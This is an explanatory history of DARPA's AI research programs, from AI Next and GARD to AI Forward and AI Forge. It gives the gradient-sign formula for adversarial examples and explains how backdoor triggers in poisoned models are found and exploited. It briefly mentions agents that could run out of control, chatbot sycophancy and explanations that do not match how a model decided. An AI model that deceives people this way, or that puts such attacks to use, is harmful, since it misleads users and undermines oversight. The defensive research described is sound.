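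By June 2022 the program had moved some of its work onto robots. DARPA (2022) announced that the robots' performance had improved in several experiments after researchers trained them entirely in simulation. Training in simulation lets a robot practice without breaking anything, but what it learns there often fails in the real world. The robot results are less direct evidence about common sense than the infant milestones, because a robot can get better at a physical task without understanding objects as a child does.

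The other track aimed for the everyday knowledge of an average adult. Researchers would build a store of common-sense facts that could answer questions about text and images. They planned to fill it by reading the web, extracting information automatically, asking large numbers of people online and writing some entries by hand. DARPA chose tests from the Allen Institute for AI, which had also used crowdsourcing to write its questions.

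The two tracks measured different abilities, so a high score on the adult questions would not have shown that a system had the infant's grasp of objects and people. A system can answer a written question about a falling cup because it has read many similar sentences, and still fail to predict what a cup in front of it will do. This is also true of language models, which learn largely from text.

### GARD and adversarial examples

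GARD, the program on defenses against attacks, was under way by March 2020, when Scherlis listed it among his office's programs. The best-known kind of attack is the adversarial example. Highnam showed the Senate one, an image of a panda altered so that a model labeled it a gibbon.

The noise added to the panda looks random, but an attacker computes it carefully. A classifier turns the numbers that represent an image into a score for each label. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can calculate, for every one of those numbers, whether raising or lowering it slightly would make the classifier's error larger. In one standard method, the attacker shifts them all by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

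x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L measures the classifier's error. The gradient, ∇ₓL, shows how changing each number in the image affects that error. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign, plus or minus, for each number and multiplies it by ε, which is small enough that a person sees no difference. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the effects of the tiny shifts add up until the classifier scores the panda image higher as a gibbon than as a panda.

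One common defense, adversarial training, adds such images to the training data with their correct labels. The classifier learns to resist the attacks it was trained on but may remain vulnerable to others. A defense can also seem strong only because the testers used weak attacks, so researchers need to test a defense against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.

Besides altering images, an enemy can "poison" a model's training data to erode trust in the model or gain control of it later, according to Scherlis's slides on GARD. A poisoned classifier may contain a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

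Carnegie Mellon University researchers in the Explainable AI program also developed an interactive tool for this problem, according to Turek. It generates adversarial examples for a suspect classifier. If the classifier is poisoned, the altered images tend to reveal patterns resembling the trigger, which a person can then cut out and test. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than the automated detectors then available. The researchers also found that an attacker did not need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

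Turek suggested that automated systems screen the models and people make the final decision. This would save human effort, but a poisoned model that passed the screening would never reach a reviewer.

### Accrediting software in a day

The Pentagon must accredit a software system before using it, and when DARPA launched AI Next, it hoped to cut that process to a day. Six months later, Highnam told the Senate that automating accreditation "now appears possible" with known AI and other technologies. His description places the work in the campaign's second thrust, the application of current AI.

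Judging by its name, DARPA's Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) program had much the same goal, but Scherlis did not include it among the 14 AI programs on his March 2020 slides. His office may have considered it software assurance, since "resilient, adaptable, and secure systems" is a separate area from AI on the slides.

Much of the work in accreditation is assembling evidence that a system is safe to use and persuading an official to accept it. A computer can run tests and check documents quickly, but a person still has to decide which risks are acceptable. Scherlis wanted engineers to plan for this from the start and manage the evidence as they built a system, so that officials could make "confident accreditation decisions".

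Software that contains machine learning makes this harder. An engineer can check a conventional program against a written specification, but nobody writes down in advance what a neural network should produce for every input. Retraining can also change the network's behavior, so evidence about an earlier version may not apply to the current one. Assured Autonomy, another program on the slides, approached the problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and with software that checks logical formulas automatically. Its example was an uncrewed underwater vehicle.

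## From AI Next to AI Forward and the programs that followed

### How AI Next ended

AI Next seems to have wound down without a formal closing. DARPA has marked the campaign's page complete, without giving a date, and no longer maintains it. The best clue to the timing is *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, DARPA's account of the campaign's successor, written after the summer of 2023. It describes the investment of more than $2 billion as already made, which fits the five-year plan's end in September 2023.

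Some of the research continued longer because each program had its own schedule. In March 2024, Matt Turek, I2O's deputy director, still described GARD in the present tense in the think tank CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). That November, the chart of AI work in DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) still included GARD and Machine Common Sense.

A separate heading for AI had also become less useful. In 2018 Walker counted about 80 AI-related programs out of 250, or about a third. In DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023), Kathleen Fisher, then director of I2O, put the share at roughly 70%. The two counts may use different definitions, but by 2023 a campaign covering all of DARPA's AI work would have covered most of the agency's programs.

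### AI Forward

Fisher took over I2O from Scherlis in May 2022, after some months as its deputy director. According to DARPA's *Dr Kathleen Fisher*, she had also been a program manager from 2011 to 2014, running programs on high-assurance computing and machine learning. Turek, who came from computer vision, joined DARPA in 2018 and ran Explainable AI for its last couple of years, so one of AI Next's program managers helped shape what followed.

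DARPA introduced its new initiative, AI Forward, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, according to ExecutiveGov. On 24 February 2023, DARPA (2023) invited researchers to apply for two summer workshops on trustworthy AI. Fisher's office wanted systems "we can trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so", as DARPA (2023) put it in March.

The workshops had three themes. Foundational theory covered what AI systems can do and what their limits are. AI engineering covered how to build systems that work predictably outside the laboratory, and human-AI teaming covered machines that people with different backgrounds could work with easily.

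Turek explained the first two in DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'* by comparing AI development to bridge building. An engineer who designs a bridge knows the load and the span, and can break the problem down into beams whose behavior is well understood. AI developers, he said, work mostly by trial and error, as if they put up a bridge, drove cars and trucks over it, and kept rebuilding it until it stopped falling down.

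About 200 people took part in the two workshops, half online in June and half in Boston around the start of August. A panel of government AI experts chose them from the applicants. The facilitators had limited each workshop to 100 people, and Fisher turned away those who only wanted to watch. Participants began by completing the sentence "Wouldn't it be great if" on sticky notes, which produced about 800 ideas, many overlapping, that they cut to 35. Small groups worked out what might make an idea possible or impossible, while other participants were assigned to find flaws in it. They finished by producing three-page white papers and ten-minute videos.

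The most popular topics were how to align AI with human intentions, how to describe social norms and values, and how to defend against people who turn those values into weapons. Attacks that use AI also came up often.

AI Forward was therefore a way of choosing research topics, whereas AI Next had covered dozens of funded programs. DARPA's descriptions of AI Forward mention no separate budget. The white papers fed into AI Exploration, the scheme for small feasibility studies, and Fisher expected to launch three topics instead of the two she had planned. If each topic led to ten awards at the 2018 ceiling of $1 million, the total would be $30 million, or 1.5% of the sum announced for AI Next. Fisher also gave the workshop material to all of DARPA's program managers to draw on for larger programs, but any influence it had on those is much harder to trace.

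### From a sticky note to a funded study

Some workshop participants proposed adding "friction" to conversations between people and machines, so that people would think about an answer and not be lulled by its confident tone. This led to a DARPA AI Exploration topic, *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT), which credits the workshops. DARPA reasoned that companies have an incentive to make their chatbots effortless to use, which can lead people to accept the output uncritically.

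Researchers were to write algorithms that track what each side of a conversation is assuming, estimate the consequences of a possible action, and decide when to slow things down. The machine might ask, "Have you explored other options?" or list its own assumptions and ask whether they are valid.

DARPA funded a team led by Malihe Alikhani at Northeastern University, with partners in Illinois and Southern California, according to Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you*. About 18 months after the workshops, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) argued in *Better Slow than Sorry* that research on dialogue systems had tried too hard to remove friction. The team's BECAREFUL project page presents that paper as a taxonomy of useful friction and also lists work on sycophancy and on reducing people's over-reliance on AI. The University of Maryland lists another FACT project,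 led by Jonathan May. Misplaced trust had already been a problem in the Explainable AI studies.

The workshops also informed DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (EMHAT). Its researchers were to use generative AI to create simulated human teammates, have them work with AI systems on tasks resembling military ones, and measure how many tasks the teams completed. Simulated people are cheap and can be very diverse, but the quality of the results depends on how closely they resemble real people. The third topic may have been FoundSci, a study of an "autonomous scientist". It appears beside the other two on the November 2024 chart, but the chart does not connect it to the workshops.

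### What the companies changed

By the time the workshops met, companies were building the most capable AI on a scale that DARPA could not match. According to Fisher and Turek's strategy slides from November 2024, Facebook had 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of $10 billion. Princeton University had 300. Facebook's chips cost more than twice DARPA's annual budget, which another presentation at the same event put at $4.1 billion.

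Fisher and Turek planned to get access to companies' models through partnerships, experiment on open models, and work on problems that nobody else would. To find those problems, they tried to predict what industry would do anyway. In 2023 they expected companies to reduce false and harmful answers without eliminating them, and a year later they rated that prediction "Yes, but brittle". They had also expected models that could keep learning new information, but judged that this had not happened.

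Turek gave CSIS several reasons why commercial AI would not meet all of the Pentagon's needs. Companies train their models on nearly everything on the internet, and even the government's large holdings of satellite images are small by comparison. Companies also look for a quick business case and a broad customer base, whereas an adversary may force the military to use AI in places it would not have chosen. A tool that summarizes documents could help with Pentagon bureaucracy, but Turek called that "a far cry from making a life or death decision". Commercial devices also tend to rely on an internet connection, which a soldier may not have.

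Turek was much less sure where the technology was going. Many researchers accepted the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that models will keep getting more intelligent as they get larger and train on more data. Turek doubted that this would lead to human-level intelligence, but said he did not know how far it could go and had never been so uncertain about the right technical approach. He wanted DARPA to hedge by pursuing some research that assumed language models would become broadly intelligent and some on smaller or hybrid systems that might be easier to inspect.

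At the November 2024 event, an official told prospective contractors that I2O's greatest shortage was of program managers for AI, according to DARPA. The office wanted people who could think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), including how to defend against it and whether it posed an existential risk, more than people who would apply AI to a problem, which it felt it already did well. None of this was in the 2018 announcement.

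### Later programs

DARPA program manager Perri Adams designed the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition with millions of dollars in prizes for systems that automatically find and fix flaws in open-source software. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave competitors access to their models, and the companies could learn about a new use for them. Turek thought the best entries might combine language models with older programs that reason over symbols, because software is made of symbols. This was close to his idea of the third wave, which he described as combining rules and statistics.

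AI Quantified (AIQ), which the 2024 chart describes as a program to "measure and model AI systems", worked on the theory behind Turek's bridge. Turek considered better evaluation one of the most important problems in the field, for both industry and the military.

The clearest successor to GARD is DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). GARD's researchers had built defenses and released some as open-source tools. But researchers had mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or under controlled physical conditions, and DARPA admitted that the risks to systems in the field were "largely unknown". SABER was to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. According to DARPA, SABER's program manager, the Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, was particularly concerned about what an enemy could do by combining different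 kinds of attack.

DARPA runs AI Forge, a broader program from 2026, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing and standards. Matthew Marge manages the program, which is meant to give university teams the computing power and models of the leading companies. NSF lists 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The partners plan to revise the challenges every six months.

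Like AI Forward, AI Forge drew its agenda from a workshop. But the White House had already named the three areas in its AI Action Plan and told DARPA to lead a program on them. Unlike the programs Walker had described, it did not begin with a program manager's idea.

Some of the challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) are close to what AI Next's leaders had asked for. The agency wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. Highnam and Browning had wanted systems that would warn users in unfamiliar conditions. DARPA also criticizes many interpretation methods for showing only that some feature "mattered", and asks for methods that identify what caused a decision. In the Explainable AI program, Druce and colleagues had also tried to identify causes.

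### Who runs the work now

Different people now hold all of these offices. Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director since May 2025, was chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's "algorithmic warfare" team, and later led the AI and autonomy portfolio at the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, according to DARPA's *Stephen Winchell*. His deputy, Tyler McQuade, returned to the agency in August 2025, according to DARPA's *Tyler McQuade*.

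Patrick Lincoln became director of I2O in October 2025 (DARPA, *Patrick Lincoln*). He came from SRI, the research institute that had studied explanations for Explainable AI. In May 2026, DARPA renamed his office the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), a name from the 1960s (DARPA, 2026). Its deputy director is J.F. Mergen (DefenseScoop, *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*, 2026). Fisher moved to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is modeled on DARPA, and was due to start as its head in February 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*, 2025).

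### Whether language models overtook the third wave

John Launchbury returned to his three waves in 2023, eight years after he first presented them. In the summary of his talk from Galois, he complains of the "many crazy claims" about ChatGPT and its rivals, and offers the waves as a way to understand such models and decide how to use them. In March 2023, Turek put language models in the second wave and said he had not yet seen a successful example of the third.

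His answer depended on how he defined the third wave. If a third-wave system must combine rules with statistics, a purely statistical model doesn't qualify, however well it performs. But in 2018 DARPA had mostly described the third wave by its abilities, such as reasoning in context and coping with unfamiliar cases. By that standard, language models have made much of the campaign's premise outdated, and they grew out of the statistical approach that DARPA expected to fall short.

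In November 2024, DARPA's Fisher and Turek still listed planning and reasoning as hard problems, citing a study in which only 12% of GPT-4's plans had worked. They called the difficulty of planning the "saving grace so far" against AI agents that might run out of control. Less than two years later, DARPA was asking researchers through AI Forge how to contain agents that set goals, make plans and use tools over long tasks. It was also asking how to check the work of scientific models that were starting to surpass human experts.

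Two of the four weaknesses that DARPA listed in 2018, both concerning reliability, are still prominent in AI Forge. AI systems lack guarantees about their performance and explanations that people can rely on. The problem with explanations has changed, however. Language models readily produce them, but an explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and DARPA now warns of "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

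Although an agency that funds reliability research has some reason to stress unsolved problems, eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies had helped agree on the list.
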